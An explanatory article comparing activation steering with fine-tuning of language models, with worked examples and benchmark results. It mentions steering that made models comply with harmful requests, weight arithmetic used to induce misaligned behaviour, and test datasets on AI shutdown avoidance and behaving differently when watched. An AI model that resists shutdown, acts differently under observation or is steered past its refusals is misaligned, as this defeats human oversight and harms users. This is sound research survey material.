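# Why linear steering of language models is brittle and often weaker than fine-tuning

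## What are activation steering and fine-tuning?

Activation steering and fine-tuning are two ways of changing how a trained language model behaves. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses for every input. Activation steering adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the intermediate results the model computes while producing text, and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often could fine-tune it on example refusals, or work out a "refusal" vector and add it whenever the chatbot runs.

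Steering takes little compute and is easy to switch off, and researchers proposed it as a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning, but it has proved unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes vectors that help on average for many behaviours but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

### Inside a language model

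A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It uses a learned table to convert each token to a vector, then passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that appears in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer.

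Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms each token's vector separately. For steering, the important point is how layers hand on their results. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

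new x = x + (what the layer computes from x)

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it. Anything an experimenter adds therefore remains in the input to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Those layers are nonlinear, so doubling the addition may not double its effect on the text.

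### Adding a vector

Write h for the activation at some chosen layer, v for the steering vector and alpha for the steering strength. Steering makes one replacement and lets the model carry on:

h → h + alpha·v

A negative alpha pushes the behaviour the other way. The experimenter also has to choose the layer and the tokens where the vector is added. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), now the standard method, adds it at every token after the user's prompt. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried every layer of the chat version of Llama 2 7B and got the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. They also had to cap alpha, because large values damaged the text.

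Here is the whole procedure with activations of only two numbers. Suppose that two examples showing the behaviour have activations (3, 2) and (1, 0), and two examples without it have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first pair averages to (2, 1) and the second to (0, 0). Subtracting gives v = (2, 1). Now a new input arrives with h = (1, 1). At alpha = 0.5 the model continues from

(1, 1) + 0.5·(2, 1) = (2, 1.5).

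An input with h = (5, 5) would receive the same push of (1, 0.5), even if the model was already showing the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as a major limitation of CAA, which does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present in a given context.

### Where the vector comes from

CAA also uses a difference in means, as in the example. Panickssery and colleagues build their pairs from multiple-choice questions. For "myopic reward", a test behaviour defined as a preference for small immediate gains, a typical question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The experimenter runs the question through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer appended and once with the letter of the patient one, and takes the difference between the two activations at the answer letter. The average of these differences over many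 questions is v. Since the two prompts differ by a single letter, most of the question's own contribution cancels out.

Averaging the paired differences gives the same vector as subtracting the averages. In the example, the pairs differ by (3, 1) and (1, 1), which again average to (2, 1). The first coordinate of this vector is 1 too small for the first pair and 1 too large for the second.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference between the activations of matched pairs, h₊ and h₋, is the fixed vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared distance left after steering. The theorem applies to distances between activations, not directly to the text the model generates. Im and Li also point out that the best vector on average can be a poor one for an individual input.

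Other recipes take the same labelled examples and extract a different direction:

- **Principal components.** Zou and colleagues, in a 2023 method called representation engineering, take the direction along which the paired differences vary most. In the example the differences (3, 1) and (1, 1) vary only in their first number, so the answer is (1, 0). This can be far from the direction that separates the two groups. If all pairs differed by exactly the same vector, which is the ideal case for steering, there would be no variation and the method would have no answer at all.
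- **Probe weights.** A linear probe is a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and the direction at right angles to that boundary can serve as v. In the example the boundary with the widest margin is the line where the first number equals 0.5, which again gives (1, 0). The second number drops out because the first is enough to tell the groups apart. A direction that is good for detecting a behaviour may thus omit part of what changes when the behaviour appears.

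The difference in means has mostly performed best in experiments. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at one layer with each kind of vector, choosing the best strength for each on separate data. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), 90% of answers matched the target with the difference in means, 82% with probe weights and 68% with the principal component of the differences. The results were closer on wealth seeking, at 62%, 54% and 56% respectively. Li and colleagues had also found that the difference in means beat probe weights on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their combined score for truthful and informative answers was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% with probe weights and 42.3% with a difference in means.

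Some sources of steering vectors do not need matched pairs. One is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a direction by looking at the texts that activate it, and can then use it as v. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues amplified this direction in 2024, the model's output shifted towards the bridge.

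The remaining option is to train v by gradient descent. The experimenter holds the model's weights fixed, starts from a random vector and adjusts it to make the desired text more probable. The objective is close to that of fine-tuning, but far fewer parameters can change.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a set of prompts x with example responses y. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum, over all tokens of all responses, of

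log P(next token of y | x and the earlier tokens of y).

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Other forms of fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also update weights, but use a training signal other than example responses.

Full freedom is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the case of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, so that each fine-tuned version needs another 350. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

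output = W₀x + BAx

Matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, where the rank r is small, and B expands them back to full size. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. On GPT-3, using rank 4 and correcting two kinds of attention matrix reduced the file for a new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as before.

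In the smallest LoRA, which has rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the correction is (a·x)b. This is a fixed direction b multiplied by a number that depends on the input x. That number is large for inputs that match a strongly, near zero for others, and negative for some. Steering also adds a fixed direction, but its multiplier, alpha, is the same for every input. Even a rank-1 LoRA can therefore learn when to apply its correction, unlike a constant steering vector.

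Steering is also a very limited kind of weight change. Many layers contain a bias, a constant they add to their output regardless of the input. Li and colleagues show that their method, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, amounts to giving the attention layers new biases. They released a version of Llama 2 with the shift written into its weights.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) sits between the two. It edits activations, as steering does, but it trains the edit and lets it depend on the input. The main variant in *ReFT* (2024), called LoReFT, replaces h with

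h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The r rows of R pick out a few directions in activation space. Rh is the activation's current position along those directions, and Wh + b is the position the edit moves it to. Training sets R, W and b, while the model's weights stay fixed. If W equals R, the terms in h cancel and the edit becomes h + Rᵀb, which is ordinary steering with a constant vector. If W is zero, the edit sends every activation to the same position along the chosen directions. In the two-number example, with R = (1, 0), W = 0 and b = 2, both (1, 1) and (3, 1) end up at (2, 1). A steering vector of (1, 0) would move them to (2, 1) and (4, 1), as far apart as before.

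The methods also differ greatly in their number of parameters. A steering vector has d parameters, where d is the width of the residual stream. For LoRA with rank r, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count per matrix as r times the sum of the input and output dimensions, which is 2rd for a d × d matrix. The table applies these formulas at a single place in a model with d = 4,096, using r = 8 for methods that have a rank.

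| Method | What it can set | Does the edit depend on the input? | Numbers at one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | One constant vector | No | 4,096 |
| LoReFT | R, W and b at one layer | Yes | 65,544 |
| LoRA | A and B for one weight matrix | Yes | 65,536 |
| Full SFT | Every entry of one weight matrix | Yes | 16,777,216 |

At the same rank, a LoReFT edit and a LoRA update to one matrix have almost the same number of parameters. The LoReFT experiments used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA in total, so the difference must come from editing fewer places or using lower ranks. LoRA usually updates many matrices at once. With rank 32 on all four attention matrices in each layer of a 50-layer model, it has 2 × 32 × 4 × 50 = 12,800 times as many parameters as one steering vector. LoRA can be much smaller, since Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough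 on GPT-3.

### Why one vector might be enough

Steering changes so few numbers that it can work only if the model already stores the relevant concept in a convenient form. Under the linear representation hypothesis, that form is a direction in the model's activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a direction that could be added or subtracted.

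For language models the hypothesis has two parts, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) sets out in mathematical terms. Intensity works by scaling: a stronger presence of a concept is a longer vector in the same direction. Composition works by addition: the representation of two concepts together is the sum of their separate representations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the second part as a formula in which the activation is simply a sum of concept vectors. Putting the two parts together gives

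h = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

where each f is the direction of a concept and each s is its strength in the current text. If f₁ stands for politeness, then adding alpha·f₁ changes s₁ to s₁ + alpha and leaves every other term as it was. One addition makes the model's internal state more polite, by a chosen amount, on any input. This is exactly what a user of steering wants.

Linear steering relies on strong assumptions about the model. Braun lists some of them: a concept must have the same direction in every context, the concept must get steadily stronger as the vector gets longer, and the directions of different concepts must be at right angles. When two directions overlap, steering along one also changes the other concept. Gender and profession overlapped in early word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "nurse".

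The strong version of the hypothesis says that models represent all their concepts as directions, and researchers have found counterexamples to it. The weak version says that models represent some concepts this way. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover a concept that fails the test. They want each claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They also distinguish between a linear probe being able to read a concept from the activations and the model using that direction to produce its output, which the literature tends to conflate. Steering depends on the model using the direction, which a successful probe does not establish.

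### The early work

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They left the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) unchanged and trained a separate vector for each target sentence. When they added a vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced that vector's target sentence almost perfectly. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-style reviews separately, and used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of new sentences, for example changing "The desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty".

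In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered models without any training. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations on other prompts. The model then continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, adding a similar vector for weddings at the most effective layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. They did not compare their method with fine-tuning, saying they were interested in lighter methods.

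Li and colleagues gave a reason to expect steering to work well, in addition to needing few resources. On TruthfulQA, a probe reading LLaMA-7B's activations distinguished true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers. If the model already holds the information, a small change to its activations might bring it out without extensive retraining. Their steering doubled the combined truthfulness score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. However, Alpaca had been fine-tuned to follow instructions in general, so the result does not show that steering adds to fine-tuning for truthfulness.

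Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to compute their contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors, then steered the fine-tuned models. For three of seven behaviours, steering moved open-ended answers further in both directions than fine-tuning alone. Steering raised the corrigibility score, which GPT-4 rated out of 10, from 6.49 to 7.28. But adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its refusal score from 5.34 to 4.42. Computing a vector took under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

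These results raised hopes that steering could replace fine-tuning with less compute and also improve models that had already been fine-tuned. However, the fine-tuning in the CAA experiment used only one pass through the data, with no search for good settings. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that steering would probably add less to a better-tuned baseline.

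## How far does steering fall behind fine-tuning?

In the largest direct comparison, steering vectors computed as a difference in mean activations score about two fifths as much as LoRA and a third as much as the best fine-tuning method. Vectors trained by gradient descent come much closer to fine-tuning and match it in a few settings.

### The AxBench comparison

Early steering papers usually tested only a handful of behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on the same data. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and steered each model at two layers. For each combination of model and layer, it drew 500 concepts from a public list of labels for SAE directions. Each concept is a short description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Many are narrow, because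 the list leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas.

Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the 72 positive examples by working the concept into its answers to instructions. The 72 negative examples are the Gemma model's own ordinary answers to other instructions. A difference in means needs both sets, while the fine-tuning methods trained only on the positive examples.

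In the test, the model answers open-ended requests from a standard collection in up to 128 tokens. If the request is for a pancake recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a good answer is a readable pancake recipe that brings in the bridge. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

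score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer with 2, 0 and 2 gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. Steering can therefore fail by being too weak, which leaves the concept out, or too strong, which makes the model stop writing about pancakes or produce gibberish.

The best steering strength varies by concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions at 14 strengths, picked the strength that scored highest on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. They did not tune prompting or fine-tuning for each concept in this way, so the protocol favoured steering.

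The judge's ratings may be unreliable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. Single ratings are therefore noisy, but the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, and averaging over 500 concepts removes much of the noise.

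The table gives the main results. The columns for the 2B and 9B models each average over two layers. Detection measures how well the same method recognises the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full SFT (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
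| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the instruction was placed before the user's request. Prompting leads overall because of its results on the larger model. On the 2B model, it is level with LoReFT. Full SFT needed too much compute to run on every model and concept, so its score covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts. On that model, it scores between LoReFT and LoRA.

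SAEs did worse than the much simpler difference in means. This surprised many researchers who had hoped to use SAEs for control. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the result to the automatic labels, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking after a re-test.

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, and it has the best score of the three fine-tuning methods, but it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged. The table therefore doesn't show that changing weights always works better than editing activations. LoReFT differs from a difference in means in that its edit is learned through training and depends on the input.

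ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, helps separate these two factors. It trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce the positive answers. At test time it adds that direction with a fixed strength, just as difference-in-means steering does, but its average score is more than twice as high. At layer 10 of the 2B model it scored 0.633 against LoRA's 0.637, and at layer 20 of the 9B model it scored 0.630 against LoRA's 0.602. Its scores fell to 0.509 and 0.401 at the later layer of each model. So at a well-chosen layer, training the vector was enough to roughly match LoRA on this benchmark, even though the added vector didn't depend on the input.

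The supervised steering vector at the bottom of the table scored badly even though it was trained with the same objective as fine-tuning. The low score seems to come from how the vector was optimised, since Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained its strength together with its direction and raised its score at layer 10 of the 2B model from 0.072 to 0.736, compared with 0.701 for LoReFT.

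### Detecting a concept and producing it

The ranking is very different when the task is to recognise a concept. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The test includes hard cases in which an ambiguous word appears in an unrelated sense. The difference in means (0.942), the linear probe (0.940) and ReFT-r1 (0.938) scored highest, with no significant difference between them. They did slightly better than asking a language model whether the concept was present.

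The linear probe therefore ranks near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing SAE directions by how well each one detected the concept in the training examples, instead of by its label. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Directions that steer well can also be poor detectors. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA and a variant of ReFT to change the behaviour of four models on 11 tasks, then used the learned directions as detectors. Averaged over layers and tasks, their accuracy was 68% to 74%, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for directions taken from probes.

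A single direction can detect each concept in the Gemma models' activations with few errors, but adding that same direction often fails to bring the concept into the text. Lee and colleagues drew this distinction between a direction that reveals a concept and one that the model uses.

### Do the results depend on the data or the layer?

The AxBench data may put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and Gemma wrote the negative ones in response to different instructions. Subtracting the averages therefore also captures any differences in subject matter and the difference in style between the two models. The pairs in CAA have much less of this problem because they differ by a single letter.

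Yang and colleagues instead used closely matched pairs of answers. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 72 instructions twice, once with the concept and once without. The researchers compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, applying the single-layer methods at layer 20. On the 2B model, the difference in means still raised the concept rating by only 0.31 points, compared with 1.08 for LoRA, 1.17 for full SFT and 1.21 for LoReFT. The SFT result covers 13 concepts, and the others cover 50.

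The difference in means also degraded the output more relative to what it achieved. It lost about as much relevance to the instruction as LoRA (0.27 points against 0.30) but about nine times as much fluency (0.26 against 0.03). When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference in means kept 46% of its English improvement in overall score, while LoRA kept 92%, LoReFT 79% and SFT 68%. Unmatched training data therefore cannot be the main reason for the gap.

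One steering method in the same test, A-PSR, beat LoRA and LoReFT on concept rating, with a gain of 1.31, but it lost 0.48 points of relevance, more than either of them. A-PSR acts at every layer and has a trained gate that changes the steering strength from token to token. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, none of the steering methods, LoRA or SFT expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also having worse side effects. This held in practically all of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, as long as the weights were fairly even.

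The choice of layer might also explain the gap. Wu and colleagues steered at layers for which SAEs were available, and a vector at one layer might be too weak. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reran all 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-2B, with answers half as long and only two test instructions per concept. They added a difference in means at layer 20 alone, then a separate one at every layer. They also trained a constant vector for every layer and a rank-8 LoRA.

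The difference in means scored 0.180 at layer 20, close to the 0.178 that Wu and colleagues found there. Using every layer raised the score only to 0.207, while the trained vectors reached 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. The trained vectors and the every-layer difference-in-means vectors are both constant and act in the same places, so the difference of 0.66 between their scores comes from how Gröger and colleagues obtained them.

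For most concepts, no steering strength made the concept appear without making the text degenerate. At layer 20 and its best strength, the difference in means produced answers that were relevant (1.92 out of 2) and reasonably fluent (1.19), but the concept was mostly absent (0.18). With vectors at every layer, doubling the best strength cut the overall score from 0.207 to 0.017 because the text degenerated.

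The average also hides how much the results vary between concepts. The layer-20 vector scored above zero on only 90 of the 500 concepts, so its overall average of 0.180 comes from an average of 1.0 on those 90 and zero on the other 410. Steering probably produced fewer than 90 of these scores, because some concepts presumably appear in the answers without it. A principal-component vector scored above zero on 76 concepts, even though it did best at the weakest available strength for nearly every concept, where it can have changed little. The trained vectors scored above zero on 435 concepts and LoRA on 446.

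Gröger and colleagues also compared computed and trained vectors on nine behaviours in 18 models from seven families, the largest being Qwen3.6-27B. They computed three kinds of vector, added each at one layer or at all of them, and tried five strengths. For each run they then reported whichever version had done best on the test questions, which flatters the computed vectors. The average was still only 0.17, against 0.68 for trained vectors. A few of the behaviours show how much the gap can vary:

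- **Answering in bullet points:** 0.88 for the best computed vector and 0.89 for the trained one.
- **Answering in French:** 0.01 and 0.43.
- **Copying the input:** 0.07 and 0.99.

Anyone who had tested only bullet points would have concluded that a computed vector is as good as a trained one.

### Broader tasks and larger models

In AxBench, models must work an often irrelevant concept into an answer, which is an unusual task. Hsu and colleagues chose tasks closer to ordinary use, including solving maths problems step by step, translating, rewriting text in a more positive tone and refusing unsafe requests. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

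Steering used a direction at each layer from a probe trained on up to 200 labelled prompts, and one fixed strength chosen using ten example completions. LoRA and ReFT were trained on the same ten completions. All methods were limited to rank 1, but Hsu and colleagues found no consistent gain from higher ranks. The table gives average accuracy over ten tasks, each with 50 test prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
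|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, fixed strength | 52.5% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| LoRA | 62.4% | 78.8% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| ReFT | 65.1% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 84.9% |

Steering trailed LoRA on every model, by 3 to 15 percentage points. It trailed ReFT by 10 to 13 points on three models and led by one point on Llama-3.1-8B, a difference too small to be meaningful with 500 test prompts. These gaps are far smaller than on AxBench, but part of each accuracy doesn't depend on the steering direction. Steering along a random direction scored between 23% and 36% over all 11 tasks.

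The comparison is biased in both directions. Steering had labelled prompts that the fine-tuning methods did not use, though such labels are much easier to produce than written completions. Ten completions is also very little data for fine-tuning. But the averages leave out the eleventh task, getting a model to comply with harmful requests, because only the steering methods succeeded at it.

Steering with a fixed strength did well on tone and style, averaging 86% on positive sentiment and 82% on ornate vocabulary across the four models. It averaged only 42% on step-by-step maths and 43% on translation. When Hsu and colleagues let the strength vary with the input, accuracy on maths rose to 76%, and average accuracy over the ten tasks exceeded LoRA's on every model except the smallest.

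*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points to a similar pattern, though it compares steering with prompting rather than fine-tuning. Steering vectors matched or beat prompting on the broadest targets but fell further behind as the targets became more specific, while prompting remained equally effective. This may be one reason the gap looks wide on AxBench, which uses narrow concepts, and much smaller on the tasks of Hsu and colleagues.

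### The Gemini experiments

A team at Google DeepMind tested whether steering could make the answers of a commercial model, Gemini 1.5, more factual. CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that this success did not carry over to 1.5, so the team trained vectors with a method called BiDPO. This method adjusts a vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse.

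The training set was 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The team also used these questions to train a rank-1 LoRA and for many-shot prompting, which puts all 256 questions and their answers into the prompt. Partway through the project, Google replaced the first version of Gemini 1.5 with a second. The table gives the TruthfulQA accuracy for each.

| Method | Gemini 1.5, first version | Gemini 1.5, second version |
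|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| Many-shot prompting | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On the first version, the vector scored nearly as well as LoRA and far better than prompting. Adding the vector to LoRA raised accuracy to 93.3%, but the improvement was smaller than the standard error. A single training step on one question produced a gain of 10.5 points and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by one point. An internal customer strongly preferred the steered model to one with a written system prompt.

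On the second version, nearly all of these advantages disappeared because the alternatives had improved. The vector's own gain rose slightly, from 16 points to 17.6. But the new model learned much more from examples in its prompt, and LoRA gained 13 points from only 16 questions. Training a vector on one question no longer had a reliable effect, and combining the vector with LoRA gave no further gain. Steering now made free-form answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. The customer now preferred the system prompt.

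The team later concluded that the first version had been unusually bad at learning from examples in its prompt. Steering had looked strong partly because it compensated for that weakness. The same could be true whenever a steering vector beats prompting on an older model.

The team also found serious faults in its data, including a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers to every question on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers. Because of this error, the TruthfulQA vector had appeared to raise accuracy from 25% to 56%, which looked like evidence that it made the model more truthful in general, when it had actually lowered accuracy. At best, the vectors left performance on HaluEval unchanged.

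The team came to regard the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA as a low-quality dataset. A vector could improve the score by making the model recognise superficial patterns in the answer options. That casts doubt on the size of every gain in the table, including LoRA's. The comparison between methods is somewhat safer, since all of them could benefit from the same patterns.

### Moving the contrast into the weights

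Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, apply the idea behind contrastive steering to weights. They fine-tune a model twice on small datasets, once on examples of a behaviour and once on examples of its opposite. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives a direction, which they add to the original model with an adjustable strength k:

new weights = original weights + k·(weights₊ − weights₋)

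Anything both runs learn, such as the answer format, largely cancels out, much as the shared question does in CAA. Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to induce misaligned behaviour. Compared with activation steering, it often carried over better to situations unlike the training data, and it changed behaviour more before the model's general abilities suffered.

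Weight steering and activation steering both start from opposed examples and end with one direction and one strength, so they match more closely than the methods in most comparisons with fine-tuning. But gradient descent produces the weight direction, and a change in weights affects the activations differently for each input. The comparison doesn't show which of these two differences matters more. Weight steering also requires two fine-tuning runs for every new behaviour, so it loses much of the compute saving that made activation steering attractive.

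## How much does a steering vector's effect vary?

Comparisons of steering with fine-tuning mostly report averages over many inputs. A low average can come from a vector that helps a little everywhere, or from one that helps a lot on some inputs and backfires on others. Suppose two vectors each act on the same six inputs, and the numbers give the change in a score for the target behaviour at alpha = 1:

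| Vector | Effect on each of six inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Unreliable | +2, +1.5, +1, +0.5, −1, −1 | +0.5 |

If effects grow in proportion to alpha, doubling alpha gives the weak vector an effect of +1 on every input. The unreliable vector's average also rises to +1, but the two of six inputs that moved the wrong way now move by −2. No single alpha fixes this, because a negative alpha would move the other four inputs the wrong way. The user would have to know in advance which inputs not to steer.

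### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of this variation, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a persona or a behaviour relevant to AI risk, such as wanting to avoid being shut down. The main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each dataset, they used 40% of the questions to compute the vector and 50% to test it.

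Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For one question,

propensity = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer).

Tan and colleagues measured the propensity at seven steering strengths (alpha) from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. If the propensity rises steadily from −2 at alpha = −1 to 4 at alpha = 1, the steerability is 3. A negative slope is called anti-steering, and it means that adding the vector makes the target answer less likely relative to the alternative.

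For every behaviour Tan and colleagues evaluated, some inputs were anti-steered, meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the inputs. They plot the share for each dataset but give no overall rate.

A share of negative slopes close to half may only mean that the vector does nothing, since slopes scattered at random around zero would be negative half the time. A negative slope can also leave the model's answer unchanged, for example when a very confident answer becomes slightly less confident. But random scatter does not explain all the results. On some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero. The vector shifted answers in the intended direction for one group of questions and in the opposite direction for the other, so the average slope does not describe either group.

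Part of the variation came from the answer format. The target answer was labelled A in half of the questions and B in the other half, and the persona datasets balanced "Yes" and "No" in the same way. Even so, steering often worked much better when the target answer had one label rather than the other. B was easier to steer towards in a dataset about accepting a change to neutral goals, while A was easier in one about whether the model knows it is a language model. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No".

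Here the label affects how far the vector can move the model's propensity. Models also tend to prefer answer A whatever the question, but that familiar bias affects the propensity they start with. Balancing the data had not prevented the problem, and correcting the model's initial preference would not remove it. On some datasets the labels explained much of the variation between questions, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

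Some behaviours hardly responded to steering, with a median steerability near zero. When Tan and colleagues searched all layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used, so a poor choice of layer was not the reason. They suggest that the data may have been too poor, that the model may not represent these behaviours as directions, or that what people regard as one behaviour may be several inside the model.

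Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. They also found high correlations with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, so the pattern appears in models of different sizes.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested 38 datasets on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and again found that steerability varied widely between behaviours. Much of the variation correlated with how cleanly the activations for the two answers separated. The slopes were fitted to averages over each test set, so the results do not show how often individual inputs moved the wrong way.

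The average effect is quite repeatable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He chose each setting using one set of questions and tested it unchanged on another. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. Anyone who checks only the average on new questions of the same kind will therefore see the expected effect, even if the vector backfires on many of them.

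### New prompts and written answers

In practice, people apply steering vectors to prompts unlike those used to make them. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans," to the system message or the user's prompt. They made the vector from prompts that lacked the sentence or contained the opposite instruction.

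Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer under the changed ones. The rank correlation between steerability under the two was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effects were smaller on average under the changed prompts, and for several behaviours the vector transferred poorly. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this relationship was weak. This is a drawback for steering, because people often use it to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

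A steering vector can lose more of its effect when the subject changes. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The vectors had the intended effect in 14 of 16 combinations of model, subject and steering direction, but the effect was clear enough to rule out chance in only nine. Where a vector had a clear effect on its original subject, it typically kept a little under half of that effect on the new one.

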